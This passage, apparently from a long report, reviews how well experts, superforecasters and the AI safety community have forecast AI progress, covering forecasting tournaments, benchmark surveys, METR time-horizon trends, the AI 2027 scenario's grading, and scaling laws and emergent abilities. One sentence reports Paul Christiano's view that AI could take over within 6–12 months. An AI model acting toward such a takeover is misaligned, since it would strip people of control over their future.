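The XPT, which ran from June to October 2022, is a larger test of the same period. Its 169 participants answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and tried to persuade each other where they disagreed. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

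| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Best score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Best score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The tournament's AI experts were clearly less wrong than the professional forecasters, which supports Steinhardt's provisional ranking. But many of these experts came from the AI safety community, so they were not a representative sample of mainstream ML opinion.

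Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The tournament's most and least accurate groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, a gap that chance could easily produce. If the experts did better on AI, they presumably did worse on other subjects.

Superforecasters and experts both overestimated progress on two climate technologies. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

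In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. The experts were more accurate on AI, where progress was fast, and less accurate on climate technology, where it was slow. People may be more hopeful about the field they choose. If so, the AI experts' better results are partly luck and are weaker evidence of skill than they appear in the table. This is only a guess, because the two sets of experts were different people, but it fits the near-equal overall scores.

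Both groups did far better than a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters in either group failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which may have been enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

The institute points out that the rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Scores on AI benchmarks can change quickly. A no-change forecast for MATH would have been badly wrong, and a trend line would have been accurate only with some luck. In 2021, the researchers who built MATH observed that scores were rising only very slowly as models got larger. Extending that trend would have missed the jump to 50% the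 following year.

The correlations between tournament participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. Accuracy therefore didn't show whose long-run forecasts to believe, which the organisers had also hoped to learn. The scores are a noisy measure of skill, because there were only 38 questions and many were easy, so they could hide a modest relationship. But these results don't currently support the claim that better forecasters are either more worried or less worried about AI.

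The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

Forecasters who took part in LEAP, the institute's current panel, had seen all of this happen. Some of their forecasts were still too low.

*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports predictions that its panel made between 20 November and 20 December 2025 about the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33% when the institute published the results. A quarter of the superforecasters had expected at least 60% by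 2030, so some panelists were much more accurate than the median.

A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so each was worth almost 7 percentage points. When the institute asked the question, the four best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. The experts' forecast of 14% for 2026 meant about two problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more by luck about one time in twenty. The forecast was still wrong under the rules of the question, but the error is weaker evidence about AI progress than "five years early" suggests.

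The panel's spring 2026 forecasts for software tasks also soon came into doubt. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures their time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks a system can complete at a given success rate. At an 80% success rate, the longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours and the median member of the public 3 hours.

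On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that this was already close to the experts' and superforecasters' medians, with more than seven months to go. This single result accounted for over four fifths of the increase that the experts expected by December, and it exceeded the public's forecast.

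The institute doesn't appear to have published a full accuracy report for LEAP, and until it does, these examples need to be interpreted with some care. A forecast that is too low can be proven wrong as soon as progress exceeds it, while one that is too high can't be proven wrong until its deadline. For example, a 2025 prediction that AI would do something by the end of 2030 can't be marked wrong before 2031. Early results from any panel will therefore contain a larger share of underestimates than the final results, even if the panel is unbiased.

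### Do the errors share a direction?

Nearly all of the recent forecasting errors on language, mathematics and code benchmarks were underestimates. The more the scores on these benchmarks moved together, the weaker the evidence that forecasters generally underestimate progress.

If each percentage in the XPT table is the chance a group gave to a result at least as good as the actual one, a well-calibrated group's percentages would be spread evenly between 0 and 100 over many questions. The superforecasters' four percentages were all 20.1% or lower. A well-calibrated group would get four percentages that low by luck about once in 600 tries if the questions were independent, and about one time in five if the four percentages always rose and fell together. The domain experts' highest percentage was 43.5%, so their chances are about 1 in 28 if the questions were independent and more than 2 in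 5 if the percentages moved together.

The four tests in the XPT provide less independent evidence than their number suggests, because the rapid improvement of large language models raised the scores on all of them. So the XPT alone is weak evidence that AI experts have a general bias, though it is somewhat better evidence about superforecasters. Other results strengthen the case. The Hypermind forecasters missed in 2022 and again in 2023, and the LEAP panel was too low on LiveCodeBench Pro in late 2025, even after years of such surprises.

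*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examined a broader set of 69 questions about AI, which Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, had commissioned from Metaculus. It found no evidence of bias across the full set. The crowd underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing and in the number of research papers. Economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, also came in slightly below the forecasts, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

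That could mean that AI improves quickly on tests while its effects elsewhere lag behind. Prieto sees problems with this reading. The computing questions were partly about the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations rather than AI training. The number of new papers over six months may depend on when conference deadlines fall. Most of the questions closed before or soon after ChatGPT's release, so they can't show how well anyone has forecast AI's effects since.

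The same results should temper the praise for Metaculus, which came first in Steinhardt's ranking based on two benchmarks. On Prieto's questions, the crowd only narrowly beat a forecast that spread its probability evenly over every possible answer. Higher scores are better, and the even spread scores 0. The crowd averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for questions of this type across the whole site. Crowds usually do well, so questions about AI seem to be harder than most. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about one million resolved questions in which forecasts generally matched outcomes, with systematic bias in some areas.

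Experts have also overestimated AI progress, mostly outside language, mathematics and code. Levermore found that progress had been faster than the 2016 forecasts in text and programming, but slower in games and robotics. Respondents in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates than respondents in 2016 for automating truck drivers, surgeons and shop assistants, but an earlier date for automating AI researchers. In Steinhardt's first contest, progress fell short of the forecast on only one benchmark, which tested whether image recognition could withstand deliberate attempts to fool it. This is a single result, but it concerns reliability, which is especially relevant to alignment researchers.

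The misses on benchmarks give the researcher choosing between her two projects less reason than they seem to for moving the survey's 2047 date for HLMI closer. HLMI covers every task, so its date depends on the last tasks to be automated, which may well be physical. A forecaster can predict a date for the Putnam that is 25 years too late and still predict one for HLMI that is too early. But if the systems that worry her would be dangerous without being able to do physical tasks, the HLMI date is the wrong one for her to use, and the record on mathematics and code is more relevant. She should expect capabilities in those two areas to arrive sooner than the median expert or superforecaster predicts.

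## How accurate have forecasters in the AI safety community been?

Experts and superforecasters have mostly underestimated progress in mathematics and code. Many people in the AI safety community expected more progress, and some wrote their forecasts down. They have predicted benchmark scores well a year ahead. Their longer-term forecasts range from impressively good to badly wrong, and only a few are precise enough to score.

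### A survey of forecasts for 2025

In December 2024, AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments to a general audience, began collecting forecasts for 2025. Epoch AI worked with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Daniel Kokotajlo founded, to analyse the 421 responses. Most respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Nearly three quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, though four fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030, 17 years before the ESPAI's date, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to something as bad as human extinction. These views are common in the AI safety community, though not all the respondents work on AI safety.

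They forecast the best score that any AI system would have on five benchmarks by the end of 2025.

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning engineering (a strong human solution scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software bugs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
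| OSWorld, everyday computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

These forecasts are good, and they erred in both directions. The largest error was on Cybench, where some respondents had expected companies to avoid reporting scores that would make their models look dangerous.

The FrontierMath forecast was less accurate than it looks. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10% too high among those who answered afterwards. The combined median almost exactly matched the result because it fell between the two.

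About a third of respondents also gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. For the five benchmarks, an average of 81% of these ranges did contain it, which is excellent calibration. For AI companies' revenue, only 58% of the ranges contained the result.

Respondents were furthest off on revenue. The median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and it reached $30.4 billion. The survey had given an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true one was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure would have given $19 billion. Respondents also overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

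The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecast was 60% for hacking, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for helping to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three, so the median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than always answering 50%. Three related questions are weak evidence, but the respondents clearly predicted benchmark results better than they predicted changes in OpenAI's danger ratings.

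AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* announced a second survey, which closed on 25 January 2026. Nobody can score it fully until the year ends. The announcement also reported how three of the project's staff ranked among 413 forecasters in 2025. Jonas Vollmer came 10th, Thomas Larsen 16th and Kokotajlo 41st. These are strong results, but they cover only staff who agreed to share their names.

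### Why equal scores matter

Epoch AI also compared respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later. Across the five benchmarks, the first group averaged −0.014 and the second 0.059, where higher is better. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39), and it was tiny compared with the differences between individuals, whose scores ranged from about −6 to 2.

A good forecasting record matters for deference only if it favours one of the disputed views over another. AI Futures Project noted that, since the respondents were about right on benchmarks and their median date for HLMI was 2030, the world would "naively" seem to be on track for HLMI in 2030. But respondents with later dates were just as accurate as those with earlier ones, so the scores give no reason to move towards either group.

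Benchmark results alone also cannot settle a disagreement like the one between Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away. Epoch AI explains that much of their disagreement is about how much benchmarks reveal about progress towards HLMI.

Of the respondents, 90% expected HLMI by 2040, so few of those with "long" timelines can have held anything like the ESPAI's view. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the safety community and mainstream researchers forecast equally well. But it does mean that the researcher choosing between monitoring tools and a theory of goals can't cite this survey to support her own date of 2031.

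### A trend line that was too slow

Many forecasters in the safety community rely on METR's measurements of time horizons. In March 2025, METR reported that the length of software tasks the best AI systems could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that the trend might have sped up in 2024. The best model at the time could complete tasks of about an hour at that success rate.

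Extending the seven-month doubling trend for 20 months gives tasks of about seven hours by November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had by then reached tasks of about a working week. Going from one hour to 40 takes a little over five doublings, or one roughly every four months. Growth was exponential, as the trend predicted, but the extrapolation was too low by a factor of about six.

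Some of the acceleration was visible early. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. A forecaster who extended the recent trend would have done much better than one who extended the full historical trend. But the right stretch of data is easy to pick in hindsight, and Greenblatt noted at the time that progress had been slower than some arguments had led him to think possible.

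Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, had come third in the AI Digest survey. In January 2026, she published a median forecast on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below roughly 40. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called that forecast much too conservative. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, and she now guessed that agents would exceed 100 hours by December if anyone could measure it. The November figure of about 40 hours is above her January median but well below her March guess, so her correction looks like an overreaction so far.

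The measurements are uncertain. METR's 95% range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few of its tasks were long enough to test the model properly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) likewise report that the skills models need for AI research are growing fast and becoming more difficult to test.

Equal steps on the trend line may not be equally hard either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were only slightly harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If that is right, the recent acceleration is more impressive than it looks, because it happened on the harder part of the scale.

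Cotra also predicted whether AI would manage ten particular tasks by the end of 2026. She gave five tasks about an 80% chance and five harder ones about 20%, so she should have expected about five successes. In August, she judged in Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026) that AI had clearly managed two of the easier tasks, finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It had probably managed a third, making a simple story game. Among the harder tasks, it had arguably done research worthy of a top mathematics journal, though perhaps not written the paper, and nobody had yet seen it organise a wedding. She thought milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had expected, but three or four successes by August are also compatible with good calibration.

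### Ninety percent of whose code?

Dario Amodei, who worked on AI safety before he co-founded Anthropic, predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. People often cite this forecast when they judge how reliable short timelines are.

Because Amodei didn't specify whose code he meant, he could choose the relevant group afterwards, which makes the forecast hard to prove wrong. Across the software industry, it had clearly failed by September 2025. In October, Amodei said that it had come true on many teams at Anthropic. That would be impressive, but most people who heard the forecast would have taken it to be about code in general.

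The share of code that AI writes is also a poor measure of the share of work it does. If AI had done 90% of the work of programming and people had spent their time only on the rest, programmers could have been up to ten times as productive. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) cites a survey in which Anthropic's technical staff reported a median speed-up of about two times. Even this may be too high, since METR had found in a randomized trial that early-2025 tools slowed experienced open-source developers.

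Anthropic has also forecast "powerful AI" by early 2027. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that this is unlikely. The author gives Anthropic some credit for making predictions, but wishes they were more precise and included intermediate milestones that people could check.

### Two scenarios

Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like" in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It described the next five years, year by year, and predicted that large numbers of people would enjoy using chatbots, that training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and that AI systems would be built from many calls to a language model. Scott Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that a reader who missed the date could take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history"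 of the following four years.

Kokotajlo's story is probably the best long-range AI forecast from that period, but parts of it were wrong. He expected AI to match human experts at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but Meta's Cicero system already ranked in the top tenth of players in an online league in 2022. He also gave AI-written propaganda a much larger part in politics than it seems to have had. He didn't attach probabilities to the events in the story, so nobody can give it a Brier score.

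Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) were more precise in *AI 2027*. In their scenario, which begins in 2025, AI automates coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median dates were somewhat later. Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, explains its format in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He says that vague claims are more likely to be true, but a detailed story gives people specific hypotheses to examine.

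FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that contributed to the scenario's timelines research, predicted that superhuman coders would take about three times as long as the other contributors expected.

In February 2026, AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 by comparing the pace of real events with the pace in the story. For example, OpenAI's valuation rose from $300 billion in April 2025 to $500 billion in October, but the scenario had it reaching $500 billion by June. The rise took six months instead of about two, so progress on that measure was roughly a third as fast as predicted.

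Across all the categories with numbers, the pace was about 65%. At that speed, the 21 months between publication and the start of 2027 would take about 32 months, so the events predicted for early 2027 would happen in late 2027. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The 65% figure doesn't count them equally because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which could have dominated the result.

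Some individual predictions were further off. The story predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would reach 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. It put the leading American company 3–9 months ahead of its rivals, while the project later estimated a lead of 0–2 months. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

The project also found an error in a graph it had published. Progress in time horizons was 1.04 times as fast as its model had actually implied, but only 0.66 times as fast as the line on the graph. Readers had noticed the gap. In the LessWrong thread *tdko's Shortform*, tdo (2025) reported that GPT-5's time horizon at an 80% success rate was 25 minutes, and a commenter pointed out that the graph's line reached four hours by the end of the year.

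Kokotajlo and his colleagues deserve credit for publishing a less flattering grade than some outsiders gave. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) had estimated that reality was only about a month behind the scenario, and that every prediction for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September. The SWE-bench result alone shows that this assessment was too generous.

In August 2026, AI Futures Project raised its grade to 70–90%. Part of this may come from a change of method, since the project dropped its old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one about SWE-bench. It also reported clear misses on China, which had not merged its AI companies into a national project as it does in the story by mid-2026, and on public concern about AI, which had hardly moved on the poll the project used. The speed-up that AI gives to AI research was also far behind. According to the newsletter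 Second Thoughts, the project graded the pace of this speed-up at 17%, mostly because it had lowered its estimate of the initial speed-up.

Three months later, that last judgement had reversed. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, used METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. They calculated that this speed-up came five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. Even the most aggressive version of their August forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November.

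Their dates have moved back and forth. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace a company's programmers was late 2029. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved it to mid-2028. By November, all of the project's forecasters thought that AI that could also replace the human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down.

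Someone who deferred to the project in January would have made noticeably different plans from someone who deferred in November, though frequent revisions are not a fault in themselves and the project publishes its reasons. The latest revision also depends heavily on one estimate of the speed-up. METR said it would not be surprised by any value between 1.3 and 3 times, and at the low end the case for 2027 would be much weaker.

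Other people changed their minds at the same time. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, now thinks AI could take over within 6–12 months. Many of these people were reacting to the same METR report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached it independently.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published another well-known set of forecasts in 2024. He claimed that secret algorithms would give American companies a lasting lead. *Situational Awareness, a Two Year Scorecard* marks this claim as wrong because Chinese models were only about 3–6 months behind. His forecast of AGI by 2027 is still open.

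### Biological anchors

Not all prominent forecasts from the safety community were early. In 2020, Cotra estimated when someone would build "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her report was the most detailed forecast of its kind, and its median was about 2050.

She first estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods. To get a range, she compared training with several biological processes. The lowest comparison was with what a human brain computes over a childhood, and her median requirement for it was about 10^28 operations. The highest was with everything animal brains had computed over evolution, at about 10^41. She weighted each comparison, assumed that better algorithms would steadily reduce the requirement, and projected how much computation the largest projects could afford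 each year. Her probability of transformative AI by a given year was the probability that those projects could afford enough computation by then.

Cotra's assumption that better algorithms would halve the required computation every two to three and a half years now looks too cautious. Her main source had found that the computation needed for a fixed level of image recognition had halved every 16 months. Over a decade, halving every 16 months cuts the requirement by a factor of about 180, compared with 32 for halving every two years.

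In 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI from 2050 to about 2040 and raised her chance of it arriving by 2036 from roughly 15% to 35%. By January 2026, she gave a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research within the year. Her revisions have mostly been toward earlier dates, which suggests that her original forecast was too late, but they don't prove it wrong, since 2050 is still far off.

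Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the research institute now called MIRI and has argued since the early 2000s that advanced AI could kill everyone. In 2021 he attacked the method, arguing that the biological comparisons were irrelevant because engineers don't build minds the way evolution did. He has since said that events proved him right. Kokotajlo draws a different lesson, because he put his own numbers into Cotra's spreadsheet at the time and, as he remembers it, got a median of around 2030. The same model could therefore support dates 20 years apart, which makes Cotra's numbers look worse than her framework but also means that the framework did little to constrain the answer. Yudkowsky declined to publish a probability distribution of his own, so nobody can check whether his would have been better.

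### Olympiad gold and Yudkowsky's record

In late 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano debated how suddenly AI would advance. Christiano expected fairly smooth progress and gave an 8% chance that an AI could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky put the chance at 16% or more. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

If Yudkowsky's number was exactly 16%, he gave the outcome twice the probability that Christiano did. Someone who had thought the two equally likely to be the better guide should then move to two-to-one odds on Yudkowsky, or 67%. Christiano had proposed the same update in advance, saying that a result like this should earn Yudkowsky one "bit" of credit. This is a real but small success for Yudkowsky. Both men thought the event unlikely, and Yudkowsky's Brier score was 0.71 to Christiano's 0.85, where lower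 is better. Christiano had given only 4% to AI solving the hardest problem. The gold-standard models of 2025 all failed on it, and several systems got full marks the following year.

Yudkowsky's older forecasts did much worse. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) that people in the safety community deferred to Yudkowsky too much. At about 20, Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would probably cause human extinction. In 2001, he thought his small team could build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, he expected a small project with a few key insights and modest computing power to suddenly pull ahead of the rest of the world.

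Garfinkel concluded that people shouldn't defer to Yudkowsky more than to any other intelligent person who has thought about AI risk for a reasonable time. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, replied that this was plainly false. In his view, Yudkowsky was among the few people who had found the important ideas early, and anyone who does original work will have a mixed record. People who make only safe claims have fewer embarrassing mistakes for critics to find. Others objected to judging Yudkowsky by what he wrote at 20, especially since he had publicly described many of his early views as mistakes.

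Ngo is right that Yudkowsky deserves credit for taking the subject seriously decades before most researchers did. But recognizing an important question and estimating the probabilities of its answers are different skills, and deferring to someone's probabilities makes sense only if they have the second. His youth is a good reason to discount the nanotechnology forecast, but a weaker excuse for the 2008 debate, when he was nearly 30 and already an influential writer on AI risk.

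The leading systems came from large companies with enormous computing power, which is clearly not what Yudkowsky described. But whether progress will become sudden once AI can do AI research is still unsettled. METR's estimate for Anthropic makes that somewhat more plausible, though it only slightly favours Yudkowsky over Christiano, who also expected AI to accelerate AI research.

### Can anyone compare this with the mainstream?

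There are several problems with concluding that the safety community is better at forecasting by comparing Kokotajlo's 2021 story with the Hypermind forecasters' miss on MATH, or the AI Digest respondents' benchmark forecasts with those of the persuasion tournament.

People remember the forecasts that came true. Kokotajlo wrote "What 2026 Looks Like" for a workshop where other people also wrote stories about the future, but hardly anyone cites theirs. To measure the community's accuracy, someone would have to collect all the stories from that workshop, and preferably all similar ones from the same years. A survey avoids this problem because it records everyone's answers before the results are known, so the AI Digest figures are better evidence than any famous individual forecast.

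The groups have also rarely answered the same question. One of the few exceptions is whether an AI would win Olympiad gold. Christiano's forecast of 8% was close to the domain experts' figure in the persuasion tournament and well above the superforecasters'. But Christiano and Yudkowsky made their forecasts months before the tournament began, their question had slightly different conditions, and the tournament's experts were not a mainstream sample.

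The most important difference may be how far ahead each group was forecasting. If one forecaster thinks time horizons double every seven months and another thinks they double every four, their forecasts differ by a factor of 2.4 after one year and by a factor of more than 14 after three. The AI Digest respondents were forecasting about a year ahead and the persuasion tournament's participants two or three years ahead, so the tournament's larger errors don't show that its participants were less skilled.

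The survey therefore gives the researcher a good reason to listen to the safety community about next year's benchmarks. But her choice of project depends more on whether HLMI will arrive before 2036, which none of these forecasters has yet shown they can predict.

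## Who was right about scaling and emergent abilities?

Many forecasts of human-level AI depend on a belief about what makes AI improve. People who think larger models trained on more data will keep getting more capable can use companies' spending plans to estimate when human-level AI will arrive, while people who think something essential is missing have to guess when somebody will find it. Researchers have argued about this since at least 2020, and enough of them wrote down their views that we can check how each side has done.

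### How a scaling law works

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls in a very regular way as models, datasets and computing power grow. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic formula as

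L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

where C is the amount of computation used in training. L∞ is a floor, the part of the loss that remains however large C gets, because text is never fully predictable. Researchers estimate A and α from smaller training runs.

A version with real numbers comes from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that DeepMind trained in 2022. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, re-estimated DeepMind's formula as

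L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of training tokens. DeepMind used about 20 tokens per parameter, or 1.4 trillion. With those figures, the last two terms add up to 0.157 and the loss is 1.974. Now make both the model and the dataset ten times larger. Computation is roughly 6 × N × D, as *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) explains, so this takes 100 times as much of it. The last two terms shrink to 0.069 and the loss falls to 1.886.

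A hundredfold increase removes more than half of the loss that training can remove, but less than 5% of the total loss. The model's typical probability for the correct next token rises from 13.9% to 15.2%.

Scaling curves can be accurate. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company, shortly after training began, predicted GPT-4's final loss very closely using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. But *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that a scaling law is a local empirical model whose slope can differ from one setting to another.

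Specialists can also get scaling curves wrong. DeepMind's published formula implied an ideal ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted its own decision to use 20. Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI reconstructed the data from one of DeepMind's charts. They found that DeepMind's margins of error were so narrow that they would have required more than 600,000 training runs, but DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500. One of DeepMind's lead authors later confirmed that the fitting software had stopped too early, so anyone who had deferred to the formula would have copied the mistake.

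### Lower loss doesn't tell you what a model can do

Users care about what a model can do, but they can't learn that from its loss. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous independent writer, explained why in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). Always choosing correctly between "he" and "she", rather than guessing at random, lowers a model's average loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. Mistakes in reasoning affect even fewer characters. A tiny fall in loss can therefore include an important new ability, but no one can tell which one from the loss curve.

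Branwen extended the curve for GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model at the time, and estimated that 1,000 times more computation would reduce its loss from 1.73 to 1.24. He said he didn't know what a model with that loss would be able to do, and that as far as he knew, nobody else did either. Since nobody could read benchmark scores directly off the loss curves, *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* tried to predict them by extending the scores of eight models of different sizes.

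Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) argued in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that extrapolating from smaller models' scores wouldn't always predict what larger models can do. They called an ability "emergent" if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. By that definition, the smaller models' scores show no trend to extrapolate.

Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that these sudden jumps were a "mirage" created by how researchers scored the tests. Suppose a correct answer is 20 tokens long and gets credit only if every token is right. If each token is independently right with probability p, the whole answer is right with probability p^20.

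| Chance that each token is right | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.004% |
| 80% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

On a test of 100 such questions, the first model would almost certainly score zero and the second would get about one right. Someone who looked only at these scores would see almost no change and then a rapid rise, even though accuracy on single tokens had improved steadily.

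*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) combines this argument with the scaling law. If the loss on every token of the answer falls towards zero at the same rate, the chance of a correct answer is exp(−c × N^(−α)), where c depends on the task. Each time scaling halves the total loss on the answer, the success rate rises to its square root. A model that succeeds 1% of the time would improve to 10%, 32% and 56% over three halvings.

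This shows that a sudden rise in scores doesn't require a sudden change inside the model. But people who use AI to write programs need every part of the program to work, so the all-or-nothing score may be the one they care about, and a forecaster who has only that score will still be surprised when it jumps.

### Can anyone predict abilities now?

OpenAI had some success in predicting how well GPT-4 would write short Python programs. Its researchers used the logarithm of the pass rate, which is sensitive to small improvements, and sorted the problems into groups by difficulty. Before training finished, they predicted GPT-4's results from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. The predictions were good for most of the groups, although GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one.

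But OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems. Its method requires every small model to solve each problem at least once, given enough attempts. It therefore can't be used for abilities that the small models never show, which are the ones Wei and colleagues were worried about.

*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) studies how the number of attempts per problem affects predictions of a model's pass rate. Its formula includes a floor of errors that more computation doesn't remove. That floor shrinks as models get more attempts and practically disappears at about 100. The curve is then simpler to extend, but it describes how often a model succeeds at least once in 100 attempts, which is much less useful to someone who needs a right answer the first time.

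Schaeffer and other researchers identified a different problem with multiple-choice tests in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). The score depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a small model gives the right option 30% and no wrong option more than 20%, so it answers correctly. A larger model gives the right option 40% but one of the wrong options 45%, so it gets the question wrong even though it gives the right option a higher probability than the small model did.

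Some jumps also seem to be real. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes an artificial retrieval task that a model can solve at a given difficulty only if it has enough layers, and changing the scoring wouldn't give a model with too few layers that ability. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that smoother scoring removes some jumps but not others. On some tasks, identical models trained from different random starting points split into those that have learned the skill and those that haven't, while the average over many models rises gradually.

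Schaeffer and colleagues were right about many of the best-known jumps, but "mirage" was too strong a word for the whole phenomenon. Wei and colleagues' practical warning has held up better, because it's still much easier to forecast the next score on a test that models partly pass than to forecast when they will start to pass one they all fail.

### What people believed about scaling

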